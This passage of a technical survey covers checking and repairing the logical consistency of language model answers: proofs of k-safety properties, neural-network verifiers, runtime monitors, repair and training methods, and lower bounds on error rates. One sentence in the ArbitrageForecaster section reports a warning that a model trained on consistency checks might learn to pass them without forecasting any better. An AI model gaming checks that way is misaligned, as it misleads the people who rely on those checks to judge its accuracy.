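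Andrews and Sarkar also asked about a stock's return on a single day two, five or ten years after the forecast. The average inconsistency scores were 0.0080, 0.0070 and 0.0077, about four times gpt-oss-120b's score for the next day. Forecasts for ten years ahead were about as consistent as those for two years ahead, but the extra years should add less uncertainty about the size of a one-day price change than about, say, who wins an election.

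## Guaranteeing a rule by proof, by design or by monitoring

A clean test result puts an upper bound on how often a model breaks a rule, but it cannot show that the model never does. A guarantee has to cover questions nobody has asked yet. Engineers can get one by proving that a system obeys the rule, building it so that it cannot break the rule, or checking each answer before the user sees it.

### Proof for ordinary programs

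Most tools that prove programs correct analyze one run at a time. They assume a condition on the input and prove a condition on the output. Self-composition lets such a tool handle a k-safety property. An engineer makes k copies of the program, gives each copy its own variables, and joins the copies into one program. The tool then assumes the relation P among the k inputs and tries to prove the relation Q among the k outputs. Gilles Barthe, Pedro D'Argenio and Tamara Rezk proposed the method in 2004 for proving that programs do not leak secrets.

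Suppose a travel site sorts hotels with the function below, which returns a positive number if hotel a should rank above hotel b. Cheaper hotels rank higher, and hotels with the same price rank by rating.

```
def compare(a, b):
    if a.price != b.price:
        return b.price - a.price
    return a.rating - b.rating
```

Transitivity takes three runs, so the composed program calls the function three times:

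```
assume y1 == x2 and x3 == x1 and y3 == y2
r1 = compare(x1, y1)
r2 = compare(x2, y2)
r3 = compare(x3, y3)
assert not (r1 > 0 and r2 > 0) or r3 > 0
```

The first line, P, makes the three calls compare A with B, B with C, and A with C. The last line, Q, requires the third result to be positive whenever the first two are. To prove Q, suppose the first two results are positive.

- If both of those calls used the ratings, all three hotels have the same price. The third call then uses the ratings too, and A's rating is higher than B's, which is higher than C's.
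- If at least one of them used the price, the price rises at that step and does not fall at the other. A is therefore cheaper than C, and the third result is positive.

These cases cover every possible hotel, including those that no test has tried.

Now suppose a programmer decides that small price differences should not matter and changes the condition to `abs(a.price - b.price) > 10`. The first case of the proof fails. A and B may be up to 10 apart in price, and so may B and C, which leaves A and C up to 20 apart. A proof tool would report a counterexample such as this one:

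| Hotel | Price | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| A | 116 | 5 |
| B | 108 | 4 |
| C | 100 | 3 |

A beats B on rating and B beats C on rating, but C beats A because it is 16 cheaper.

Loops make such proofs harder, because the tool needs a statement about the copies that stays true from step to step. The difficulty depends on how the copies are lined up. Itzhaky, Shoham and Vizel (2023), in *Hyperproperty Verification as CHC Satisfiability*, discuss a program that sums the squares of the whole numbers in an interval. The rule is that an interval gives a larger sum than any smaller interval inside it. If the copies for 2 to 5 and 3 to 4 move in step, their totals are 4 and 9, then 13 and 25, so the larger interval starts out behind and the proof has to track by how much. If the copy for 3 to 4 waits until the other reaches 3, the totals are 4 and 0, 13 and 9, 29 and 25, and 54 and 25. The larger interval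 is then ahead after every step, which is much easier to prove.

One could also prove exactly what the program computes and derive the rule from that. D'Osualdo and colleagues point out that this is usually a much stronger claim than the rule requires, and so harder to prove.

### DESCARTES

Sousa and Dillig developed Cartesian Hoare Logic, a set of proof rules for statements of the form "if k runs of this program start with inputs related by P, they end with outputs related by Q". With these rules, one can reason about the loops of all k runs in lockstep and drop any branch that P makes impossible, without first writing out the whole composed program. Their tool DESCARTES applies the rules automatically to Java code.

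DESCARTES was first tested on 34 comparison functions, 20 with bugs and 14 repaired, mostly from programmers' help forums. It proved all three rules for comparison functions in every repaired version and found a violation in every buggy one, taking 1.2 seconds on average. Eight of the 20 buggy functions obeyed the swap rule and broke only rules that involve three runs, so a tool limited to pairs of runs would have missed those bugs.

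They then ran it on 62 comparison and equality methods from popular projects on GitHub. It proved every rule for 52. Of the ten it flagged, five had bugs and five were false alarms. Plain self-composition, which runs the copies one after another, failed on 52% of the correct functions from the two experiments and took about 20 times as long on the rest.

### Proof for neural networks

A simple neural network multiplies, adds and applies the function ReLU(x) = max(0, x) in a fixed order without loops, so k copies of it fit into one query to a solver. ReLU makes the query hard to solve because it behaves differently for positive and negative inputs. *Relational DNN Verification With Cross Executional Bound Refinement* (Banerjee and Singh, 2024) explains that an exact query may need a separate whole-number variable for every ReLU in every copy, and that solving time grows exponentially with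 the number of these variables. A network with 1,000 ReLUs has up to 2¹⁰⁰⁰ combinations of cases for one run and 2³⁰⁰⁰ for three.

Verifying each run separately would take less computation, but it can fail to prove a rule that holds. Suppose a faulty camera distorts every picture in the same way. For each of two pictures, some small distortion makes the network misclassify it, but no single distortion makes the network misclassify both. The rule "never wrong on both pictures" therefore holds, but checking each picture separately can't prove it, because the network can be wrong on either one.

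Practical verifiers therefore analyze the runs together but replace each ReLU with straight lines that bound it from above and below. If the rule holds for everything between the lines, it holds for the network, but an apparent violation may exist only because the bounds are loose. Some verifiers then split the problem into cases, such as a ReLU's input being positive or negative, and try again with tighter bounds.

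With such bounds, Banerjee and Singh's verifier RACoon handled up to 50 runs of networks that read handwritten digits in under 16 seconds, and up to 25 runs of networks that classify small photographs in under 25 seconds. Suresh, Banerjee and Singh (2024), in *Relational Verification Leaps Forward with RABBit*, added splitting and compared 50 runs at a time, with a limit of 50 minutes. They proved that one photograph classifier gets at least 59.8% of pictures right under the worst shared distortion. With the best earlier method, the proven minimum was 55.0%. Neither verifier can handle networks trained on very large image collections such as ImageNet.

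These are large values of k, but the input to each run stays close to one chosen picture, whereas the hotel proof covers all possible inputs. Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks*, come closer to full coverage with a two-run rule that similar inputs anywhere in a given region must get similar outputs. For the image networks, though, that region was again a small neighborhood of one picture. The networks had between 305 and 9,518 neurons, and the time limits ranged from seven minutes to two hours. The verifier and the older method it runs first together settled 319 of 817 problems, or 39%. The rule may be false in some of the others.

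### What blocks a proof for language models

Language models are far larger than these networks. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) describes verifying even a single run of a network with more than a few million neurons as a challenge. Llama 3 8B, a small language model, has about 459,000 units in its feed-forward layers alone and computes them again for every token (a word or piece of a word). A 100-token question therefore involves about 46 million unit computations, and checking transitivity involves three such runs. The model's attention layers also multiply computed values by one another, an operation that verifiers built for ReLU networks do not cover.

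Random sampling is another obstacle to proof. *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence* (2024) treats a statement about all runs as a statement about all inputs, which works only if the input determines the run. A language model that samples its answers usually gives every possible next word a nonzero probability. Unless the engineer cuts off the unlikely words, every combination of answers can occur, including every cycle, so transitivity over all possible answers is false and no verifier could prove it.

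Ordinary programs that make random choices raise the same problem. *Hyper Hoare Logic* (Dardinier and Müller, 2023) gives the example of a program that adds an arbitrary whole number to a secret and publishes the sum. Any secret could have produced any sum, so the sum doesn't rule out any secret. Yet the program breaks the usual two-run rule for secrecy, because two runs with the same public input can publish different sums.

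In *Software Verification of Hyperproperties Beyond k-Safety*, Beutner and Finkbeiner (2022) verify rules which say that for any k runs there exists a further run that matches them in some way. For a language model, one such rule would be that any answer it can give to a question, it can also give to a paraphrase. This is not a k-safety property, because no finite number of runs proves that an answer is impossible. The rule is also too weak to be useful here, since a model that says yes 99% of the time to one wording and 1% of the time to the other would pass. A useful proof would have to concern the model's most likely answer or how often it gives each answer.

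The remaining obstacle is writing the premises as formulas. In the hotel proof, P is three equations. For image networks, it limits how much each pixel may change. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) describes the oldest benchmark for network verification, an aircraft controller whose inputs are quantities such as distance and speed. But nobody has a formula that is true of two pieces of text exactly when one denies the other, so a solver cannot determine which pairs of questions the rule covers.

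A fixed template avoids this problem because the wording alone determines how "Is it false that X?" relates to "Is it true that X?" If the list of items is also finite and the model always gives its most likely answer, asking every question can prove the rule holds without a solver. For 50 cities, 2,450 questions cover every pair in both orders, which is enough to check all 19,600 triples. The guarantee applies only to those cities, that wording and that version of the model.

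### Consistency by design

A developer can also make violations impossible whatever the model does. To rank items, the system gets one score per item from the model, stores it, and answers every comparison by looking up two scores. If A's score is above B's and B's is above C's, then A's is above C's, so a cycle cannot occur. The swap rule holds too, and 50 items take 50 queries instead of 1,225. The scores must be stored because cycles can return if new ones are requested for every comparison and they vary.

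This design gives up direct comparison, even though two essays that both deserve 7 out of 10 may be easy to tell apart side by side. With 50 items and whole-number scores from 1 to 10, at least 100 of the 1,225 pairs must tie. Breaking ties by a fixed order keeps the ranking transitive but adds no information.

Scores also cannot represent a non-transitive standard, such as that of an employer who prefers whichever of two job candidates is ahead on two of three qualities. And they prevent cycles that could warn of errors, since even a model that assigns dates at random never produces a cycle if it stores them.

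For probabilities, the corresponding design is a joint distribution. The system lists every way the events could turn out, gives each a probability so that the total is 1, and calculates all its forecasts from this list. For two events A and B, the list might be:

| Outcome | Probability |
|---|---|
| A and B | 0.30 |
| Only A | 0.20 |
| Only B | 0.10 |
| Neither | 0.40 |

The forecast for A is 0.30 + 0.20 = 0.50, and the forecast for B given A is 0.30/0.50 = 0.60. The forecast for "A and B" can only be 0.30. The system has no separate query for it, so the 0.45 that allowed a Dutch book in the earlier example cannot arise.

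The list doubles in length with each new event, so 20 events need more than a million entries. A Bayesian network shortens it by assuming each event depends directly on only a few others. If each of the 20 depends directly on at most two earlier ones, 75 numbers are enough. The forecasts then ignore any dependence the network leaves out.

Someone also has to know how the events are logically related. Forecasts can obey the laws of probability and still give a positive probability to an impossible outcome, such as Argentina winning the World Cup but going out in the group stage, if the list includes that outcome. The system also cannot answer a question about an event that is not on its list.

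A language model's next-word probabilities form a joint distribution over texts, so the probabilities of all possible replies to one prompt add up to 1. Replies to two different prompts can still contradict each other about the world.

### Monitoring answers in use

A monitor is a program that checks a system's answers during use and can hold an answer back. For a rule such as "never output X", it needs to check only the current answer, but for a k-safety property it must also store earlier answers, because a new answer may violate the property only in combination with answers given long before.

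*Monitoring Hyperproperties* (2018) distinguishes systems with a fixed number of parallel runs from those whose runs arrive one at a time, possibly without end. A chat service is the second kind, so its monitor can need more and more memory. The paper offers a way to store fewer runs. In *Canonical Representations of k-Safety Hyperproperties*, Finkbeiner, Haas and Torfah construct monitors that detect a violation in whatever order its runs appear. For transitivity, the answer that completes a violation may be the one about A and B, B and C, or A and C.

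Suppose the monitor has stored 1,000 answers and k is 3. A new answer forms a group of three with every pair of stored answers, which makes

1,000 × 999 / 2 = 499,500 groups.

If the monitor must try the three answers in every order, it needs about 3 million checks for one new answer. With k = 4, there are 166,167,000 groups. A computer can check half a million groups of three simple labels almost instantly. But if another language model has to judge whether the answers in each of those groups conflict, at a hundredth of a second per group, checking one new answer takes 83 minutes.

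Rankings allow a much faster method. Before the monitor releases "A over B", it uses the stored answers to find everything ranked below B, then everything ranked below those items, and so on. If it finds A, the new answer would complete a cycle. This search uses each stored answer at most once, so it takes about 1,000 steps instead of 499,500, and it finds cycles of any length.

A monitor needs to find longer cycles because one that checks only triples can reach a comparison where it must reject both answers. It would accept the earlier four-item cycle of A, B, C and D, and either answer to "A or C?" would then complete a cyclic triple. The search would have rejected the last answer in that cycle, D over A. As long as the stored answers contain no cycle, at least one answer to any new comparison is safe. If "X over Y" and "Y over X" would each complete a cycle, the stored answers must already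 contain a chain from Y down to X and another from X down to Y, and together these chains form a cycle.

The monitor can therefore replace a forbidden answer with its opposite, but this lets earlier answers override later ones. Suppose the true order is A, B, C. The model wrongly ranks C over A, then correctly ranks A over B and then B over C. The monitor changes the last answer to C over B, so the user gets two wrong answers instead of one.

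Someone must also decide which answers have to agree. A forecast can reasonably change when news arrives, so a monitor should compare only forecasts based on the same information. Checking across users requires a record of what the system told each of them. Checking within one conversation needs much less memory, but the system could then tell two users opposite things.

With free text, the monitor also has to recognize that two questions are related, which again requires the missing definition of P. If a language model makes that judgment, any violations it misses get through. The monitor could hold back more answers when in doubt, but *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (2023) points out that a monitor that lets no input pass without a warning makes any network safe but useless. The paper instead proposes a statistical guarantee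 based on how confident the monitor is when it classifies an input as safe or unsafe, and on how likely a future input is to be one it can classify with that confidence.

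## Repairing and training models to satisfy the rules

A developer whose model breaks a rule can change the prompt, correct the answers afterwards or retrain the model. All three can reduce violations. But a violation does not show which answer is wrong, so a repair can replace a right answer with a wrong one.

Suppose the true order is A, B, C, and a model ranks A over B, B over C and C over A. Only the last answer is wrong, but reversing any one of the three gives a consistent ranking:

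| Answer reversed | Resulting ranking | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | None, because of the cycle | 1 |
| C over A | A, B, C | 0 |
| A over B | B, C, A | 2 |
| B over C | C, A, B | 2 |

Each possible repair changes one answer, so aiming to change as few answers as possible doesn't determine which repair to use. If one of the three answers is wrong, changing one at random leaves 4/3 wrong answers on average, more than before the repair. Choosing a useful repair requires further evidence, such as the model's confidence in each answer or its comparisons with other items.

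### Changing the prompt

Fluri and colleagues tried to make GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 more consistent by adding instructions and a worked example to the prompt. The model had to write the opposite of the question first, then answer both together. That way, it would reason about the same pair whichever question the tester asked. This makes the answer longer but requires no extra calls to the model.

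The table gives the share of question sets with strong violations before and after the change:

| Check | Question sets | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5-turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | 175 | 10.9% → 2.9% | 52.6% → 37.1% |
| Paraphrase | 104 | 12.5% → 17.3% | 30.8% → 41.3% |
| Bayes' rule | 51 | 58.8% → 68.6% | 68.6% → 51.0% |

GPT-4's violations on negation fell from 19 pairs to 5. Its violations on the other two checks increased, but each increase comes from only five question sets and could be due to chance. GPT-3.5-turbo also got worse on paraphrases, so that side effect may be real. Either way, better consistency on negation did not improve consistency on paraphrases.

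In a second prompt, Fluri and colleagues told the model to rewrite each question in a standard form and answer that version, so that paraphrases of the same question would get the same answer. Paraphrase violations instead rose slightly, to 14.4% for GPT-4 and 37.5% for GPT-3.5-turbo. The models did not always rewrite paraphrases into the same standard question, and Fluri and colleagues suspect that the instructions also confused the models. Newer models may follow such instructions better.

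Xu and colleagues found that giving judge models a checklist of criteria slightly reduced intransitive preferences. Letting the judges declare ties increased both intransitivity and position bias.

### Combining many comparisons

Developers can also leave the judge unchanged and combine its comparisons into one ranking. Xu and colleagues replaced AlpacaEval's fixed baseline with a tournament in which GPT-4-Turbo compared every pair of 20 chat models. They then fit Bradley–Terry scores to the results and ranked the models by score, so the ranking could not contain a cycle.

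If the only data are a single cycle of three, the scores are equal because nothing favors any item. With more items, other comparisons can show which answer to reverse. In the earlier example, the judge follows the order A, B, C, D, E except that it picks E over A. A has three wins and E has one, so a ranking by wins corrects the mistake. But it also ties A with B and D with E, two pairs the judge had compared correctly.

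Xu and colleagues compared their ranking with Chatbot Arena's, which is based on people's votes for the better of two models' answers. They used the Kendall correlation, which is the share of model pairs that both rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The tournament raised the correlation from 82.1% to 86.3%. Twenty models make 190 pairs, so the number of pairs ordered differently fell from 17 to 13.

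These figures include a correction for the judge's preference for long answers. Without it, the fixed-baseline ranking had 35 pairs in the wrong order and the tournament had 30. Correcting for length reduced the fixed-baseline count by 18, and switching to the tournament reduced it by only four more. The preference for length was the larger problem, but it is perfectly transitive, so no check for cycles would have revealed it.

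The tournament needs 190 pairings instead of 19. To add a model later with fewer pairings, Xu and colleagues match it only against models close to its estimated strength. On a leaderboard of 20, this takes 5 pairings instead of 19 and gives nearly the same ranking.

With several judges, one can also give more weight to the reliable ones. Qian, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Who can we trust?*, extend the Bradley–Terry model so that the chance that judge k prefers item i to item j is

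1 / (1 + exp(−(sᵢ − sⱼ)/σₖ)),

where sᵢ and sⱼ are the items' scores and σₖ measures how noisy the judge is. If two items are one point apart, a judge with σ = 0.5 prefers the better one with probability 0.88, and a judge with σ = 2 with probability 0.62. The method estimates all the scores and all the σ values together, without any human labels.

Qian and colleagues report that this consistently beats averaging the judges' probabilities, and that the estimated σ values closely track how often each judge produces cycles. However, a judge that always and confidently prefers the longer text would look very reliable by this measure, and could bias the shared ranking toward longer texts.

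### Using the model's confidence

In 2022, Eric Mitchell and colleagues built ConCoRD, a system that corrects a model's answers to related questions. It collects several candidate answers to each question from the model and uses a second model to judge which pairs of answers conflict. A solver then picks the combination that best balances the first model's confidence in its answers against the conflicts between them.

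Suppose P implies Q, and a model gives P a probability of 0.95 and Q a probability of 0.4. Its preferred answers are yes to P and no to Q, which conflict. If the solver rules out that combination, it can score each remaining one by multiplying the probabilities of its two answers. Yes to both scores highest, at 0.95 × 0.4 = 0.38, while no to both scores 0.05 × 0.6 = 0.03. The solver therefore changes the answer about Q to yes.

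This repair works if the model is less confident when it is wrong. If P and Q are both false, the model was confidently wrong about P, and the repair replaces its correct answer about Q with a second mistake.

ConCoRD's constraints also cover only pairs of answers, so they cannot express a conflict that requires three answers, such as the earlier example about a train's arrival time.

### Removing conflicting claims with QXR

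QXR, the method by He and colleagues, can find conflicts among any number of claims. It repeatedly asks a language model whether a group of claims is consistent, and uses the answers to narrow an inconsistent group down to a minimal inconsistent set. It then removes a claim from that set and repeats the process until the model judges the remaining claims consistent.

Take four claims:

1. The train arrives at 8 or at 9.
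2. The train has a dining car.
3. The train does not arrive at 8.
4. The train does not arrive at 9.

QXR searches with an older algorithm called QuickXplain, which splits the list in half. It keeps claims 3 and 4 in place while it finds which of claims 1 and 2 are necessary for the conflict. It then drops any unnecessary claims from the first half and searches the second half the same way.

| Claims checked | Consistent? | What follows |
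|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | No | There is a conflict |
| 3, 4 | Yes | The conflict needs something from the first half |
| 2, 3, 4 | Yes | It needs claim 1 |
| 1, 3, 4 | No | It does not need claim 2 |
| 1 | Yes | It needs something from the second half |
| 1, 4 | Yes | It needs claim 3 |
| 1, 3 | Yes | It needs claim 4 |

The minimal inconsistent set is claims 1, 3 and 4. QuickXplain took seven checks to find it, two more than leaving out one claim at a time would have taken. But for a hundred claims of which only three conflict, QuickXplain needs a few dozen checks instead of about a hundred.

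QXR must now remove claim 1, 3 or 4. If the train really arrives at 8, claim 3 is false. Removing claim 1 would make the list consistent but delete a true claim and keep the false one.

In He and colleagues' experiments, QXR found one conflict at a time, so every claim in the conflict was an equally good choice for removal, and a fixed tie-breaking rule determined which one to remove. This can remove more claims than necessary when conflicts overlap. If one claim contradicts two others, removing it resolves both conflicts, but QXR may remove one of the others first and then need a second removal. He and colleagues suggest a higher penalty for removing claims from reliable sources, but they have not tested this.

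An experiment compared QXR with a single request for the largest consistent subset of the claims. The test lists had about 30 claims each and came from VitaminC and FEVER, two fact-checking datasets. The score, F1, has a maximum of 1 and combines the share of kept claims that belong in the correct subset with the share of that subset that the method keeps.

| Model | VitaminC, single request | VitaminC, QXR | FEVER, single request | FEVER, QXR |
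|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.611 | 0.976 | 0.989 | 0.964 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.762 | 0.966 | 0.944 | 0.962 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.837 | 0.981 | 0.897 | 0.983 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.954 | 0.975 | 0.976 | 0.985 |

As a baseline, keeping every claim would score about 0.92 on VitaminC, where the average list has 28 claims and a repair must remove only four, and about 0.94 on FEVER. QXR beats both baselines, but most single requests on VitaminC scored worse than keeping every claim, usually because the models removed far too many.

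On VitaminC, only 65% of the claims Opus 4.6 kept belonged in the correct subset, compared with 86% of the full list. Another possible explanation is that reworded or malformed replies lowered its score, because the prompt required the model to repeat each kept claim in full.

Opus 4.6 did better with a single request than with QXR on FEVER, and so did Sonnet 4.5 on a third test with conflicting retrieved documents (0.882 against 0.870). QXR also needs dozens of model calls instead of one. The scoring accepts any smallest possible set of removals, so these results do not show whether QXR kept the true claim in each conflict.

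### Arbitraging forecasts

The arbitrage metric for forecasts already contains a repair. To find the largest guaranteed profit, the trader moves inconsistent prices to consistent ones, and a forecaster could simply report the new prices. Paleka and colleagues built ArbitrageForecaster on this idea. To answer a question, it

1. writes the related questions that a chosen check requires,
2. asks an ordinary forecaster all of them,
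3. calculates the trader's consistent prices,
4. returns the new price for the original question.

If the ordinary forecaster gives P a probability of 0.5 and not-P 0.6, ArbitrageForecaster returns about 0.45 for P. When asked about not-P, it generates the negation of that question. If the negation is worded the same as P, ArbitrageForecaster uses the same two forecasts and returns 0.55, so the two answers add up to 1.

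ArbitrageForecaster can still give a question and its paraphrase different answers, because it adjusts each using its own paraphrase, and paraphrasing a paraphrase may not restore the original wording. Suppose a question gets a forecast of 0.5, its paraphrase 0.6, and a paraphrase of the paraphrase 0.7. ArbitrageForecaster uses 0.5 and 0.6 to answer the original question, returning about 0.55. It uses 0.6 and 0.7 to answer the first paraphrase, returning about 0.65, so the two answers are still 0.1 apart.

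Applying the method to its own output can shrink such gaps, but each level of the negation check doubles the number of forecasts. Four levels take 16 forecasts per answer unless the system reuses some.

With GPT-4o mini as the ordinary forecaster, adding levels generally reduced violations of the chosen check. The negation check improved most, followed by the paraphrase check and then "ExpEvidence", which averages over two conditional forecasts. Using the negation and paraphrase checks together improved both, but other checks and accuracy did not reliably improve.

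The missing gain in accuracy is not very surprising. For a negation pair, the returned forecast is roughly the average of two estimates of the same probability, here 0.5 and 0.4. Averaging cancels errors only where the two estimates err differently, so any error they share remains. For a gap of 0.1, the Brier score improves by only the 0.0025 calculated earlier, which would be hard to detect in a few hundred questions.

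Paleka and colleagues warn that a model trained on these checks might learn to pass them without forecasting any better. They suggest drawing checks at random during training, or having an opponent look for questions on which the model is likely to be inconsistent.

### Training on cleaned comparisons

Retraining a model adds no computation to each later answer. Liu and colleagues developed REPAIR, which removes contradictions from the human comparisons used to train a judge. It scores each item by subtracting its losses from its wins and dividing the result by its number of comparisons. It then ranks the items by score and writes a new set of comparisons that all follow the ranking.

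To test it, they took people's choices between summaries, reversed 10% of them at random and trained Llama 3 8B on different versions of the data. The last column gives how often the model reversed its choice when asked which summary was worse instead of better.

| Training data | Agreement with people | Five-item sets without a cycle | Same choice after a swap | Reversed choice for "worse" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
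| None | 64.3% | 81.1% | 70.2% | 63.8% |
| Comparisons with 10% reversed | 70.3% | 91.9% | 88.4% | 61.0% |
| REPAIR | 70.1% | 95.4% | 91.2% | 60.8% |
| REPAIR plus "worse" questions | 69.7% | 95.2% | 90.5% | 87.9% |

Most of the improvement in transitivity came from training on the noisy comparisons. REPAIR added another 3.5 percentage points, but it also increased the number of comparisons from about 15,000 to 31,000, so part of this gain may come from having more data. The cleaned labels are consistent with each other but can still be wrong, and agreement with people did not improve.

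Here too, improvement on one rule did not lead to improvement on another. The model became much more transitive, but it got better at "worse" questions only once the training data included them.

Developers often train a small judge model to imitate a larger one, which can pass on the larger judge's inconsistencies. *ELSPR* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) cleans the larger judge's comparisons. That judge, Qwen2.5-Max, compared 14 chat models' answers to each question, with every pair shown in both orders. If its choice changed with the order, the pair counted as a tie.

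ELSPR finds groups of answers in which a chain of wins or ties leads from each answer to every other. Any cycle lies within such a group. The method ranks the answers in each group by their number of wins and discards the comparisons that disagree with that ranking, which leaves about 80% of the data.

Unlike REPAIR, ELSPR does not reverse any labels. But in a cycle of three answers with no other links between them, each answer has the same number of wins, so ELSPR treats them as tied and discards all three comparisons, even if two of them are correct.

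Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B separately on the full and the cleaned data. Its rate of non-transitivity was 64.3% with the full data and 50.5% with the cleaned data, compared with 68.0% for Qwen2.5-Max. Removing a random 20% of the comparisons made little difference, so the smaller data set does not explain the improvement. Some of it may come from reduced position bias, because ELSPR discards at least one of the two judgments whenever Qwen2.5-Max changed its choice when the answers were swapped.

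These rates are far higher than the shares of cyclic triples in other studies because they count answers rather than triples. An answer counts if it belongs to any group with a cycle or an inconsistent pattern of ties. If a judge ranks seven answers correctly except that it picks the last over the first, only 5 of the 35 triples are cyclic, but all seven answers count.

The cleaned data reduced non-transitivity by almost 14 percentage points, but agreement with people rose only from 66.5% to 67.1%, or about four of the roughly 650 questions in that test.

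## Whether passing these checks can stand in for being correct

A violation of a sound rule proves that a model has made a mistake, so the violation rate sets a minimum for its error rate. Passing the checks does not limit how often the model can be wrong, which is why training could make judge models much more consistent but hardly more accurate.

### The smallest error rate that fits the violations

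Suppose a tester applies a sound rule to N question sets of k questions each, and a share v of the sets break it. Each of those vN sets contains at least one wrong answer. The test has kN answers in total, so the average error rate is at least

vN / kN = v/k.

If 12% of triples are cyclic, at least 4% of the comparisons are wrong.

Sometimes the bound is exact. The judge that ranked five items correctly except for picking E over A got one of its ten comparisons wrong, and three of its ten triples were cyclic. Its violation rate of 30%, divided by three, equals its error rate of 10%.

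The bound can also be checked against CRTBench, which has an answer key. GPT-5.4-mini contradicted itself in at least 38.6% of the five-question families, so at least 7.7% of its answers must have been wrong. Based on its scores on the individual questions, the actual error rate was between about 9% and 11%.

The bound is much weaker for a bad judge. A judge that flips a coin makes 25% of triples cyclic, which proves only that at least 8.3% of its answers are wrong, although half of them are. On a long list, the share of cyclic triples cannot rise much above 25%, so a transitivity test can never prove that much more than 8% of the comparisons are wrong. Negation pairs can prove an error rate of up to 50%.

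The formula counts an answer once for every question set that includes it. Suppose a model wrongly says that Argentina will win the World Cup, and the tester pairs this answer with 100 false claims that a win would imply. If the model correctly rejects all 100, every pair fails and the bound is 50%, but only one of the model's 101 answers is wrong. Complete rankings avoid this problem because every comparison belongs to the same number of triples. If a share of up to s of the question sets may be faulty, the bound falls to (v − s)/k.

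The bound also requires each question to have a correct answer. If a model's choices of the funnier joke form cycles in 12% of triples, at least 4% of the choices would have to change before a single ranking could fit them all. This doesn't show that 4% of the choices are wrong, since there may be no correct answer.

### False worlds that pass every check

Both models and people can be consistent but inaccurate. A model that ranks 50 cities in reverse order of size gets all 1,225 comparisons wrong without producing a cycle. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner et al., 2025), five people were asked which of two blog posts a man had written. Their answers never broke the swap rule, but only 60% were correct on one set of questions and 53.8% on another, where guessing would get 50%. A language model trained on correct answers reached about 80%.

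Some rules exclude more patterns of answers than others. The last column of this table shows whether a model could give the opposite of every correct answer and still pass.

| Rule | Questions | Possible patterns | Patterns that pass | Do the opposite answers pass? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three unrelated claims and their negations | 6 | 64 | 8 | Always |
| Complete ranking of five items | 10 | 1,024 | 120 | Always |
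| p, q, "p and q" | 3 | 8 | 4 | Only if p and q are both true or both false |
| Ten claims, each implying the next | 10 | 1,024 | 11 | Only if all ten claims are true or all are false |
| Every logical combination of three unrelated claims | 256 | About 10⁷⁷ | 8 | Never |

Negation pairs stay consistent when every answer is flipped, because the model still accepts exactly one claim in each pair. This is usually not true of implications. If Argentina gets through the group but doesn't win the cup, flipping the correct answers gives the impossible result that it wins the cup but goes out in the group.

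The last row shows how little this helps. Three claims can be combined into 256 logically different statements, such as "p or q, but not r", and a model that answered at random whether each one is true would almost certainly fail the checks. Yet eight patterns of answers pass, one for each way the three claims could be true or false, and seven of the eight are wrong.

Adding more rules of the same kind cannot guarantee correct answers. Without an answer key, the tester can know that a rule is sound only by knowing that it would hold in every situation that might be the real one. A model whose answers accurately describe any one of those situations will therefore pass every such rule, even if that situation is not the real one. To rule out the false ones, the tester has to know some fact about the real situation.

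### A three-answer test that certifies almost every answer

For some mathematical functions, a consistency check does put an upper limit on errors. The best-known example is a test by Manuel Blum, Michael Luby and Ronitt Rubinfeld. It applies to functions that take a string of n bits and return 0 or 1. Strings are added bit by bit without carrying, so 1 + 1 = 0 and 110 + 011 = 101. A function f is linear if

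f(x) + f(y) = f(x + y)

for all x and y. Every linear function reports whether the number of ones in certain fixed positions is odd. The test picks x and y at random and checks the equation, which takes three answers.

Let v be the probability that f fails this test, and d the share of inputs on which f differs from the nearest linear function. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory for Probabilistic Polynomial-Time Reasoning*, give a proof that, apart from small error terms and for v below 1%,

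v/3 ≤ d ≤ 5v.

The left side is the v/k bound with k = 3, and the right side is the upper limit that the rules for language models lack.

If 1,500 random tests find no failure, the tester can be 95% confident that v is at most 0.2%, and therefore that f agrees with some linear function on at least about 99% of inputs. When n = 100, the tester can reach this conclusion about roughly 10³⁰ inputs from only 4,500 answers, three for each test.

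As a small example, suppose a program should report whether the first and third bits of a three-bit string add up to an odd number, but is wrong about 110:

| Input | 000 | 001 | 010 | 011 | 100 | 101 | 110 | 111 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Program's answer | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With x = 110 and y = 001, the program gives f(x) + f(y) = 0 + 1 = 1, but f(x + y) = f(111) = 0, so the test fails. One wrong answer in eight makes the test fail for 18 of the 64 possible pairs, or 28%.

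The same structure makes it possible to correct the program without knowing where it is wrong. To find the answer for x, the tester picks a random string r and calculates

f(x + r) + f(r).

If f is right on both x + r and r, the contributions from r cancel and leave the right answer for x. Each of these two strings, taken separately, is equally likely to be any string, so if f is wrong on a share d of inputs, the result is wrong at most 2d of the time.

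For x = 110 and r = 001, the calculation is f(111) + f(001) = 0 + 1 = 1, which is correct. Six of the eight choices of r give this answer. The other two, 000 and 110, require running the program on 110 itself. A majority vote over several random choices of r will therefore usually correct an answer that the program always gets wrong. If d is 1%, a vote over five choices is wrong less than once in 10,000 times. By contrast, reversing an answer in a cyclic triple can add another error.

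However, passing the test shows only that f is close to some linear function, which may not be the intended one. A program that always answers 0 is linear and always passes the test, but it would be wrong on half of the inputs in the table.

Devadas and Rubinfeld (2015), in *A Self-Tester for Linear Functions over the Integers with an Elementary Proof*, deal with this problem for programs that multiply by a fixed number b. A program that multiplies by 8 when it should multiply by 7 still satisfies the equation. To test for the intended multiplier, they use b × 2ⁿ, which the tester can work out independently because in binary it is b followed by n zeros. About 800 random checks then give at least a 75% chance of catching a program that is wrong on an eighth or more of its inputs, however large n is.

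For linear functions of bit strings, a few known answers are enough to detect a program that is close to the wrong function, because any two different linear functions disagree on exactly half of all inputs. Such a program has only about one chance in a thousand of matching ten correct answers at random inputs.

### Why open-ended questions lack this structure

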